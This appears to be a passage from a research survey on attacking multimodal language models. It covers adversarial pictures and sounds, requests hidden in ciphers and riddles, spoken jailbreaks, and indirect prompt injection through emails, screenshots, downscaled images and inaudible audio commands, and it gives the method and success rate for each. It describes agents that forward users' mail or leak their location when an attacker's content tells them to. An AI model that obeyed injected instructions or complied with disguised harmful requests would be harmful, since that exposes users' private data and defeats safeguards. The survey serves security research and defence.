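Their explanation draws on prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by optimising part of its input and leaving its weights alone, often with only a few examples. The picture may have worked in the same way, with the 66 sentences as examples of a generally harmful style of answering. MiniGPT-4 also had weak safeguards to begin with. The first row of the table shows that it already gave harmful answers to about half of the requests about violence and disinformation when given an ordinary picture. LLaVA with the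 language model LLaMA-2-Chat is a stronger test, because LLaMA-2-Chat had undergone much more safety training. There, a computed picture raised the share of toxic continuations of provocative texts from 9% to 52%.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, showed that pictures can do more than remove refusals. They summed the loss over many user requests so that the picture would work whatever the user typed. Their main target was also LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat. One picture made the model reply with a fixed sentence that advertised a malicious download. Another made it write a command to email the user's text to the attacker, which could leak private data if software ran the command. A third was a jailbreak. They ran all the tests on requests that had not been used to compute the pictures.

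| Largest change per pixel value | Fixed sentence | Leaking the user's text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary picture) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 steps of 255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 steps | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8 steps | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 32 steps | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Text attack with 32 tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

The attack almost never works with a limit of 2 steps but usually works with a limit of 4, and changes of 4 steps are very hard to see. The jailbreak did worse with no limit than with a tight one. Bailey and colleagues suspect that, without a limit, the image fitted its training target too closely, so the model produced the compliant opening but didn't go on to answer.

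The last row of the table qualifies the claim that pictures are the weak point. The text attack there was new in 2023 and much stronger than those Carlini and colleagues had used. For jailbreaks, its success rate came within ten percentage points of the best picture attack's. Pictures were far ahead only when the attacker wanted exact control over the output. Leaking an email requires that control because every character of the command must be right, while a jailbreak can succeed with many different answers.

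Bailey and colleagues also computed pictures that imitate a written instruction, in this case one stating that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. The pictures were designed to make the model's output probabilities resemble those produced by the written instruction. With the best picture, 85% of answers to test questions fitted the false claim. For example, the model gave the Tiber as the river beside the tower. Reaching 85% took much larger changes than the other attacks, and when changes were limited to 8 steps, the rate was only 5%.

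An attacker may control only part of the picture, such as one advertisement in a screenshot of a web page. A square covering 7% of the picture, always in the same place, made the model produce the fixed sentence in 95% of cases. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture to work reliably.

Defenders can try to remove the computed pattern before the model sees it. Qi and colleagues added noise to their pictures and had an image generator restore them. For pictures with no limit on the changes, toxic output fell from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the level of an ordinary picture. The method worked less consistently on the picture with the smallest changes, reducing toxic output from 54% to between 38% and 50%. Qi and colleagues had not designed their attack to survive cleaning, and they warn that an adaptive attack might get through. Bailey and colleagues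 found that their movable squares withstood both added noise and heavy compression, although the squares had not been trained to do so. The squares contained recognisable shapes and bits of text, which survive such treatment better than fine noise.

### Attacks through sound

Researchers have studied sound much less than images. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involved pictures or video and 9 involved audio. The same mathematics applies to both, because a sound wave is also a long list of finely adjustable numbers. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contains 160,000 values, slightly more than the picture above.

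In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos. They computed one ten-second sound and added it to the soundtrack of every video, repeating it in longer videos. They didn't change the images or the questions. On one set of questions, VideoLLaMA2's accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 3.9%. The model's average confidence fell only from 93% to 85%, so a system that flags uncertain answers would miss most of these failures.

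The attack combined six objectives. One of them alone flipped 89% of correct answers by pushing the audio encoder's output away from its output for the clean sound. An attacker can do this without knowing the right answer or using the language model. Directly lowering the probability of the right answer flipped only 10% in the same comparison, but 93% in a longer run with more data. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which attack needs less time and data than of which one can work.

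The attack makes a model give wrong answers but does not obtain help that the model should refuse. The added sound is also clearly audible. In the most successful version, it carried about four times as much energy as the original soundtrack. Hussain and colleagues describe some of the other versions as having low distortion, but even in those the added sound was roughly as strong as the original. Loudness alone doesn't explain the effect, because the sound that flipped 96% of answers on general videos flipped only 14% on videos of musical performances. All the experiments changed digital files, and none tested sound played aloud and picked up by a microphone.

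The study's evidence on whether such sounds transfer to other models is sometimes unclear. Sounds computed on one model flipped fewer than 5% of correct answers on two others, but the test used only the weak objective, which flipped just 4% to 10% even on the models the sounds were computed for. The encoder results are better evidence, because a sound computed to disturb VideoLLaMA2's encoder changed that encoder's output much more than any other tested encoder's.

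### Reaching models whose weights are secret

Outsiders don't have the weights of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they compute pictures on an open model, called the surrogate, and rely on the pictures also working on the closed model, which is called transfer. Pictures that steer language models transfer much less reliably than the adversarial digits of 2013.

Bailey and colleagues used LLaVA to compute pictures meant to make a model write the fixed sentence, then tried them on BLIP-2, another open model. None worked, and pictures computed on BLIP-2 also failed on LLaVA. They then computed a single picture using two models at once. It succeeded in 99.8% of cases on one and 80.6% on the other, so the two models shared a weakness, but it still failed every time on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the picture had pushed that model in the intended direction, but not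 far enough.

Qi and colleagues had more success with a looser goal, which was to make models produce toxic text. A picture computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic text from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which contains the same language model, and from 9% to 18% on LLaVA, which contains a different one. The 58% and 18% are the best results from several pictures for each pair of models. Transfer seems to be easier when the models are related and when many different outputs count as success.

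*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), by Schaeffer and colleagues, reports a further attempt that failed. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, cite it as evidence that such attacks often fail after even minor changes to a model's architecture. In their own tests, an older attack computed on the open model Qwen2-VL worked for 98% of harmful requests on that model but only 0.6% on Qwen-VL-Chat, a model from the same family.

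Cui and colleagues concluded that earlier pictures relied on details peculiar to the surrogate model, and designed an attack called UltraBreak to avoid this. They moved, rotated and rescaled the picture at random while computing it, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Only coarse patterns survive this, and the finished picture contains shapes that resemble letters. They also changed the loss to reward any output close in meaning to the target, instead of requiring exact words as earlier attacks had. They used one picture, computed on Qwen2-VL, for all requests.

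| Model attacked | Harmful answers with no attack | With UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Five other open models, average on the benchmark SafeBench | 41% | 71% |
| The same five, average on the benchmark AdvBench | 6% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

Part of this success came from a written instruction that UltraBreak adds to push the model to comply. In a separate comparison on four of the open models, the attack obtained harmful answers to 25% of the AdvBench requests with the instruction but no picture, and 58% with both. The picture had not been computed for these models, so its effect transferred to them.

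The attack showed no sign of transferring to the two frontier models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the rates for these models are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 requests. If so, the difference on GPT-5 is a single request and the fall on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is five, which could be chance. Cui and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the surrogate being much smaller than these models. In their tests on open models, larger surrogates generally produced pictures that transferred better, and larger targets were harder to attack. They lacked the computing power to try a surrogate of frontier size, so nobody knows whether the main obstacle is size or better safety training.

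By contrast, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports average success rates of 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, an older attack that writes the harmful request into the picture as readable text, reached 17.3% and 19.7% on the same models.

Zhang and colleagues started from two pictures that each jailbreak an open model. When they mixed the two in 21 evenly spaced proportions, only 12 of the mixtures worked. They then searched for a curved path between the two pictures, and all 21 pictures sampled from it worked. If successful pictures generally form such connected regions, a defender gains little by recognising and blocking individual ones.

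To make the attack work on other models, they trained two small classifiers for each target. One predicts from a picture whether the target will answer or refuse, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. The attack then looks for a path whose pictures do well on the surrogate and that the classifiers predict will draw a harmful answer from the target. In tests on open models, removing either classifier cut the success rate on the targets by 15 to 31 percentage points.

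This is closer to an adaptive attack than to ordinary transfer, because the attacker has to collect responses from the target to train the classifiers. That may explain part of the difference from UltraBreak, which uses no information from the target. UltraBreak also used one picture for all requests, while the transferable pictures of Zhang and colleagues are each tied to a particular request. A developer has a chance to notice the attack, since the attacker must first send the target many suspicious pictures to collect the responses.

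It is hard to say how much of the 42% and 47% is due to the pictures, because the main results for these two models don't include the rate for the same requests with an ordinary picture. FigStep is a poor substitute because it uses different wording and puts the request in a different place. The missing rate could be high, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 24% and 30% of the requests in the UltraBreak test without any attack.

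The choice of requests raises a similar doubt. The benchmark has 13 categories, including financial, legal and health advice. Cui and colleagues dropped these three from one of their own tests because models may reasonably differ on whether such answers are harmful, so including them can inflate success rates. Leaving them out hardly matters here, since the average over the remaining ten categories is still about 40% for GPT-5.6 and 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For illegal activity alone, the rates are lower, at 21% and 30%.

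### Open-weight and closed models

There is strong evidence that computed pictures can steer open-weight models, and it has not weakened with newer models. In the October 2026 tests, Zhang and colleagues computed pictures directly on the model they were attacking and reached average success rates of 84% to 98% on three recent open models. Developers should assume that anyone who has the weights can find such pictures.

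Computed images add little for a malicious user of an open model, who can retrain it instead. The greater danger is to people who run an open model honestly. An attacker cannot alter their copy, but can use the public weights to compute an image that steers the model, then place it where any unmodified copy may read it, such as on a web page that an AI agent visits. Bailey and colleagues point out that many consumer products are built on open models.

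The evidence on closed frontier models is weaker and mixed. UltraBreak had no measurable effect on two of them. *Jailbreak Connectivity* reports higher success rates, but without the comparison that would show how much the pictures contributed. Computed pictures are probably not the easiest way to jailbreak these models today. For example, the picture-symbol code that Azulay and colleagues tried on Claude Haiku 4.5 often worked, and it needs no gradient.

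Keeping the weights secret makes the attack harder, but a developer should not count on this protection to last, because surrogates are getting larger and attackers have started to learn from the target's own responses. A convincing test before release would therefore let the attacker query the model while computing the pictures, and would run the same requests with ordinary pictures for comparison. Unlike an outsider, the developer can also compute pictures on the model's own weights to estimate what an attacker could do if transfer stopped being an obstacle.

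## Harmful requests conveyed through pictures, speech and puzzles

To compute an adversarial picture, an attacker needs the model's weights or a good substitute for them. The attacker needs neither if the picture carries its message openly, because frontier models can read text in a picture and recognise what it shows. The attacker can write a harmful request in the picture, say it aloud, or split it between picture and prompt so that it becomes harmful only when the model combines them. Anyone who can upload a file can try these methods, even on a closed model.

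### Why refusals may not carry over to a new channel

The main explanation is still mismatched generalisation, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023). A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, from a very large and varied dataset. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer and less varied examples. The model's abilities and refusals both extend beyond the training examples, but the abilities extend further. The model can therefore understand some kinds of request that it never learned to refuse, and it answers them as it would any other request.

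Their clearest example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. Claude v1.3 refused a harmful request in English but complied when they encoded it. Large models probably learn Base64 in pretraining, but safety training is unlikely to include such unnatural text. The near-total failure of Franco's fixed disguises, which included ciphers, suggests that developers have since closed much of this gap for text.

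Making a model bigger does not solve the problem by itself, and may widen the gap, because a bigger model learns more in pretraining and its safety training may not be extended at the same pace. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the related idea that a model may resist several disguises individually but fail when they are combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

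*Jailbroken* describes a second weakness, competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing it would conflict strongly with the training to follow instructions. A picture can exploit this too, for example by making a request look official. An attack that succeeds with a picture is therefore weak evidence of mismatched generalisation unless the same request fails as text.

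### Text drawn in a picture

Early attacks, such as FigStep, moved the words of a request into a picture. The MM-SafetyBench test set pairs questions with pictures that contain key words, a related scene, or both. Azulay and colleagues tried these older methods on six newer models, allowing up to five attempts per request.

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench, most successful type of picture |
|---|---|---|
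| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 60.8% |

Both methods are weak against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but FigStep still worked for nearly half of the requests on Claude Haiku 4.5. It worked more than four times as often on the larger of the two open-weight Qwen models as on the smaller one. A developer cannot assume that an old attack no longer works on its model just because it fails on another developer's.

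In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (January 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues ran all 5,040 MM-SafetyBench prompts. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 5% of them, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL to 10% each, Grok 4.1 Fast to 15%, and Doubao 1.8, from the Chinese company ByteDance, to 21%.

The same request might have worked when typed, so these figures don't show whether drawing the text made a difference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *MMJailBench*. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of accompanying picture, and two ways of delivering the instruction, typed or drawn. They ran the resulting 16,320 cases on each of 16 models. Drawn instructions did not consistently succeed more often than typed ones. The effect of drawing depended on the model, and the wording of the request mattered most.

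Models also refused less often when the accompanying picture was related to the task, especially if it showed an identity card or authorisation document. This looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalisation, because the picture makes the request seem legitimate.

### The same requests in pictures and in text

The most informative experiment on disguised requests is the one by Azulay and colleagues, because they built a text version of each attack for comparison. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and four types of attack:

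- In the cipher, symbols stand for the words of the request, and a second picture gives their meanings.
- In object replacement, a harmless object takes the place of a dangerous one in a realistic scene, and the surroundings suggest what is missing.
- In word replacement, the same happens to a word on something like a book cover or a sign.
- In the riddle, the model has to solve picture analogies to find the missing words.

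In the last three attacks, the typed request contains blanks and looks harmless without the pictures. The text version of the cipher replaces the words with invented ones and supplies a written key. Both replacement attacks have the same text version, which uses sentences with a replaced word, and the riddles also have a written version.

Three AI models classified each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. Each answer received the majority label, or the lowest-scoring one if there was no majority. An attack succeeded on a request if at least one of five attempts led to full compliance. The table lists the picture version first and the text version second.

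| Model | Cipher | Object replacement | Word replacement | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% / 10.7% | 4.1% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 8.1% | 13.8% / 39.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% / 89.3% | 52.0% / 58.8% | 32.8% / 58.8% | 52.2% / 67.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% / 15.1% | 45.6% / 19.0% | 48.6% / 19.0% | 6.3% / no figure |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% / 5.7% | 11.5% / 16.9% | 14.4% / 16.9% | 13.2% / 24.5% |
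| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% / 86.8% | 35.6% / 29.5% | 51.5% / 29.5% | 29.6% / 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% / 84.9% | 41.1% / 39.0% | 58.1% / 39.0% | 38.4% / 62.3% |

The cipher result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best evidence that a model can refuse a request in text but comply with it in a picture. The picture version worked for 65 of the 159 requests and the text version for 17, although both hide the same words in the same way. Almost half of the difference comes from cybercrime, where the picture version worked for 24 of 33 requests and the text version for 2. For misinformation, each version worked for 9 of 27 requests.

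Azulay and colleagues conclude that the failure is systematic, but their table supports a narrower claim. It contains 23 pairs of picture and text results. The picture version succeeded more often in 11 pairs and the text version in 12, including all five riddle pairs. With the cipher, only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a difference of more than about eight percentage points, and the difference for GPT-5.2 amounts to four requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern to Claude Haiku 4.5. Using pictures made no difference with the cipher but more than doubled the success of the replacement attacks.

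Particular models therefore have gaps for particular kinds of picture, probably where their safety training was thin, but pictures in general are not a reliably weaker channel. This still fits mismatched generalisation, but a developer cannot predict the gaps from the channel alone and has to search for them in each model.

Some of the comparisons are also fairer than others. The two ciphers match closely, down to the decoy symbols in the key. A photograph and a sentence may give different clues to a missing word, so the replacement results partly reflect how good the clues were. For the riddles, the researchers tried every combination of up to three riddles for each of up to four missing concepts, as many as 81 in all, so those success rates favour the attacker more than the others do.

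### Decoding the request before refusing it

A model can recognise an ordinary harmful request on reading it. When the request is hidden in a cipher or riddle, the model has to work out what it is before judging whether to refuse, so the attacker relies on the model's ability to reason. In early trials, Azulay and colleagues found that models often just described the pictures unless the prompt told them to decode the content first.

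A model can fail to solve the puzzle or fail to recognise the harm. A weak model does not solve the puzzle and gives a useless answer, which counts as a failed attack even though no safeguard stopped it. A stronger model solves it and may then comply or recognise the harm, sometimes too late. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 decoded a request about credit card fraud, gave detailed instructions, and ended with a refusal.

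The judges' labels allow the two steps to be separated. The last column below excludes misunderstandings and gives the share of the remaining answers that fully complied. Partial compliance accounts for the small remainder in each row.

| Attack, model and version | Misunderstood | Refused | Complied | Complied, leaving out misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5, picture | 37% | 46% | 14% | 21% |
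| Cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5, text | 1% | 95% | 4% | 4% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-VL-32B, picture | 13% | 20% | 62% | 71% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-VL-32B, text | 2% | 33% | 60% | 61% |
| Riddle, Claude Haiku 4.5, picture | 68% | 26% | 5% | 17% |
| Riddle, Claude Haiku 4.5, text | 37% | 38% | 22% | 35% |
| Riddle, Qwen3-VL-235B, picture | 70% | 12% | 17% | 56% |
| Riddle, Qwen3-VL-235B, text | 38% | 27% | 34% | 55% |

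These rates are per answer, so they are lower than the best-of-five rates above. In all four comparisons, the model misunderstood the picture version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 still complied more often with the picture cipher than with the text cipher, because it refused half as often. Even among the answers that showed understanding, it complied about five times as often with the picture cipher, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

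Picture riddles worked less well than written ones against Qwen3-VL-235B only because the model solved fewer of them. When it did solve a riddle, it complied equally often in both formats. If it could solve picture riddles as well as written ones and its refusals did not improve, its compliance would rise from 17% to about 35%. Azulay and colleagues warn that attacks that fail today because models see poorly may become stronger as vision improves.

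Claude Haiku 4.5 fits this account less well. Excluding misunderstandings, it refused 80% of the picture riddles and 60% of the written ones, so it was more careful with pictures here. This may be because the picture riddles it solved had the most blatant answers.

Whether a more capable model is safer depends on what it does after decoding a disguised request. The picture cipher succeeded 15% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 98% on the less capable Gemini 3 Flash. But word replacement worked more often on Pro, at 49% compared with 33%. All four picture attacks had success rates below 15% on GPT-5.2. Attackers can hide requests in more ways when a model is more capable, but the model also has a better chance of recognizing them, and developers can train it to use its reasoning to do so.

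Measurements inside two Qwen models suggest how a model can understand a harmful request without refusing it. Earlier research had found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In Qwen3-VL-32B, harmful text activated this direction strongly, harmful pictures moderately, and pictures with a replaced object hardly at all. In a smaller Qwen model, words such as "weapon" remained prominent in the later stages of processing even after the replacement, so the model had apparently inferred what was missing. Replacement in text also weakened the refusal signal, so the picture accounts for only part of the effect and the disguise contributes too. Azulay and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the result from the smaller model rests on 20 pictures and their altered versions.

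However well an attacker hides the request, the harmful answer usually comes out in plain language, where an output filter can catch it.

### Harmless picture, harmless prompt

In *Beyond Visual Safety*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested divided requests on models that generate pictures. They gave each model a picture and a prompt designed to look harmless, and the prohibited content emerged only when the model combined the two. GPT-5 produced a prohibited picture for 98% of 110 requests, and Gemini 1.5 Flash for 95%.

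The choice of requests makes this result stronger than many others. The researchers had noticed that GPT-5 would draw some offensive content, such as general violence, without any jailbreak, and that earlier studies had counted such pictures as successes. They kept only kinds of content that GPT-5 normally refuses, and confirmed that it rejected all 110 requests when asked directly. Two text-only attacks had success rates of 2% and 4% on GPT-5. However, these came from other researchers and work differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the picture.

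Models do much better when nobody has designed the combination of picture and text to deceive them. Ma and colleagues tested five models on 167 cases in which a harmless picture and a harmless text can together lead to an unsafe answer. The models answered safely in 87% to 98% of these cases. They can therefore recognise harm that arises from a combination, at least when the clues are not hidden.

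A picture can also help an attacker even when nothing is hidden in it. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026) had an AI attacker hold long conversations under a respectable pretext, such as police work. Letting the attacker add harmless pictures from the internet raised its success rate on 100 harmful requests from 63% to 84% on GPT-5 and from 59% to 65% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In most of the successes on GPT-5, the model revealed harmful information in the safer alternative it offered instead of answering the harmful question.

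The rise on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only six requests and could be chance. The rise on GPT-5 is too large to be chance, but replacing the AI model that played the attacker had almost as much effect, raising success on GPT-5 from 63% to 79% without any pictures. The pictures may have helped, but the deceptive conversation accounted for most of the successes.

### Speech and video

For speech, the closest equivalent to the experiment with text versions is *Now You Hear Me* (2026), which compares a story-based jailbreak in written and spoken form. Depending on the set of requests, speech raised the success rate by 12 to 27 percentage points on GPT-4o Realtime and by 2.5 to 13 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Qwen2.5-Omni, it lowered the rate by 14 points on one set and 7 on another.

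The study concludes that such models are systematically more susceptible to spoken instructions, but the results for one of its three models, Qwen2.5-Omni, contradict this. That model already complied with 99% of the written requests in the first set, so speech could hardly raise the rate, but that does not explain why the rate fell. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these results should not be read as rates for current voice assistants.

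Video has received even less attention. Only 4 of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated deal with it specifically. According to *SceneJail* (2026), most attacks on video models adapt methods for still pictures. These attacks put the request in the frames as text, show footage related to it, or spread it over several frames or clips. *SceneJail* uses a video scene in which the request would seem natural, and adjusts the attack to the model's responses.

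Spreading a request over time makes detection harder, because a filter that checks single frames may not flag any of them. More footage also seems to weaken refusals by itself. For *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 2,920 videos, each made up of several short clips related to a harmful request, and tested them on eight models. Attacks succeeded more often with more clips. Videos worked better than still pictures, and moving footage better than static footage. This fits mismatched generalisation, since a long and varied video is probably further from the examples in safety training than a single picture. It also fits the finding in *MMJailBench* that related pictures weaken refusals, because every extra clip adds related material.

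Video models can also recognise harm without refusing. *Sparse Evidence, Decoupled Decisions* (2026) cites an earlier study, V-DEAL, which paired harmful videos with harmless-looking questions. Models recognised the harm more than 81% of the time but complied in 48% of cases. Better recognition alone would not fix this, because the models often complied even when they had recognised the harm.

### How far the benchmarks and judges can be trusted

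How often picture attacks succeed depends heavily on which attacks the testers include. When Ma and colleagues combined MM-SafetyBench with two other sets of ready-made picture attacks, GPT-5.2 answered safely 97% of the time on average, compared with 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59% for Doubao 1.8. In their text tests, which used 30 attacks, GPT-5.2 answered safely only 54% of the time, and it withstood all 30 attacks for 6 of 100 requests.

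Despite these figures, pictures are not a safer channel than text. Some of the text attacks adjusted to the model's replies over many turns, but the researchers left comparable attacks out of the picture tests because generating the pictures takes too long and the results are unstable. GPT-5.2 also scored higher on the picture attacks than on ordinary harmful requests with pictures, where it answered safely 92% of the time. The ready-made attacks apparently no longer work against it, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

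Small samples are a particular problem for the most dangerous subjects. The picture cipher never worked on GPT-5.2 for chemical and biological requests, but only 19 of the experiment's 159 requests were of this kind. With no successes in 19 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 15%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The judges make errors too. In the experiment by Azulay and colleagues, all three judges agreed on 84% of 3,975 answers, and they split between refusal and compliance on fewer than 1%. Their most common disagreement, on about 6% of answers, was over whether the model had complied or misunderstood, so the figures that separate these two outcomes are less certain than the refusal rates. The paper also defines success inconsistently. Its main text requires full compliance, but its appendix on word replacement includes partial compliance, which may overstate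 the success of the picture version of that attack.

Some of the models tested also served as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each had one of three votes on their own answers. In *MMJailBench*, GPT-5 was the only judge for the main results, and it also had the lowest attack success rate, at 2%, compared with a high of 78%. GPT-5 may well be the safest of the 16 models, since other studies also find OpenAI's models hard to jailbreak, but a model that fails to identify harm when writing an answer may also fail to identify it when judging that answer.

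A response correctly judged as full compliance may still be about something minor. One of the cipher's successes on GPT-5.2 was a list of well-known programs for collecting email addresses from websites, and 11 of its 13 successes on that model were requests for misinformation. The cipher had fewer successes with chemical and biological requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, but that result is more relevant to a decision about release. It worked for 1 of the 19 requests as text and for 5 as pictures.

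## Hostile instructions in the screens, pages and recordings an agent reads

A user who disguises a harmful request wants the model to comply. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The target is usually an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mail program, and reads a great deal of text by strangers along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example, which runs as follows:

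1. The user asks the agent to summarise an inbox.
2. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns the new messages, including one from the attacker.
3. That message contains hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address.
4. If the attack works, the agent calls the mail tool again and forwards them.

The mail program accepts the last step because the command comes from the user's own agent and account. The attacker needs no password and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger for Google's Gemini, which uses tools to reach users' private data but must also read data from untrusted sources.

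### Why a model may obey text it should only read

A well-written program sends commands and data to a database separately, so the database never executes the data. By contrast, a language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens, and runs the same computations over all of it. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins and who supplied it, but these are also input, and the model learns in training how much weight to give them. Nothing in the computations prevents a sentence in an email from determining the model's next action.

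AI companies try to supply the missing boundary by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions by authority. When two sources conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat an order in an email as information about what the email says, not as an instruction to follow.

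An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. Someone who asks it to install a program expects it to follow the steps in the manual. The agent has to judge whether each step serves the user's request, and an attacker can word a malicious step so that it appears to serve that request.

This may be why indirect injections have worked better than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against two other versions, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

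Developers can also mark untrusted text more conspicuously, a method called spotlighting. Google DeepMind (2025) tested it alongside other defences, including paraphrasing the incoming text and asking the model to check its own answer. The defences worked well against simple attacks, but spotlighting and self-checking became much less effective once attackers adapted to them.

### Hidden text in pictures and on screens

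Many agents operate a computer by taking a screenshot, deciding where to click or what to type, and then taking another screenshot. Everything on the screen becomes input, including advertisements, chat messages and file names. A filter that checks only a page's text misses words drawn in a picture. The user could read those words, but may not be watching or may overlook pale letters on a pale background.

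Sometimes the user cannot see the text because it appears only in the shrunken copy of a picture that the model receives. Many systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. If a system reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height, each pixel of the small picture replaces 16 pixels of the large one, and simple methods calculate it mainly from a few of those 16. An attacker who knows the method can alter just those few so that they form words in the small picture.

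The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this kind of attack on several Google products in August 2025. In Gemini's command-line tool, a harmless-looking picture made the agent send the user's calendar data to an outsider. The agent's settings let it use the necessary tool without asking the user. Trail of Bits recommended showing users the picture the model actually receives.

Anthropic measures how often hostile content on web pages hijacks its browser agents. Its test has 110 environments, and the agent encounters each attack either in a screenshot or in text extracted from the page. The testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, then ran each one ten times on newer models. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the injected instruction. Without safeguards, 6.04% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1. At least one attempt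 succeeded in 18 environments for Fable 5 and 10 for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic then switched on classifiers that inspect incoming content and outgoing tool calls, after which only one attempt succeeded against Fable 5 and none against Fable 5.1. This is encouraging, but the attackers had not adapted their attacks to the classifiers or the newer models. Anthropic also doesn't report separate results for screenshots and extracted text, so we can't tell which is more vulnerable.

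Anthropic's test of agents that control a whole computer is harder, because an automated attacker optimises its attacks on the 14 test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. By September, only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, a large improvement even if the two tests were not identical.

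### Commands hidden in sound

A microphone picks up everyone nearby, so an attacker can reach a voice agent without getting it to open a page or a file. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who plays a command while the user is talking to an agent. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and cannot control what the user says.

The researchers prepared 200 pairs of harmless and malicious instructions, generated speech for both, and disguised the malicious ones in ten ways. Some disguises move the command to frequencies that people cannot hear. Others distort it until it resembles noise, or keep it audible but use a foreign language, a dialect or an unusual speed. They mixed the disguised commands with the user's speech and gave the recordings to 11 models with simulated tools. Another AI model judged which instruction each model had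 followed.

On average, the models followed the hidden command in 49% of trials. They completed the user's own request in 25%, compared with 76% without an attack. The best inaudible method succeeded in 82% of trials, foreign-language commands in 72%, and whispered commands in 6%.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary, attack-free requests, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 93%. Flash-Lite therefore seemed resistant partly because it had difficulty following spoken instructions, much as weaker models withstood picture riddles because they failed to solve them.

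The main test used digital mixtures, which is a weakness when testing inaudible attacks, because they depend on how a real microphone distorts very high-pitched sounds. Liu and colleagues therefore also played attacks aloud to the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent, while 20 volunteers from their laboratory asked it about the weather and a travel route. Inaudible commands worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. When the command was in a dialect or foreign language, volunteers might hear a voice but not understand the words. In one demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker.

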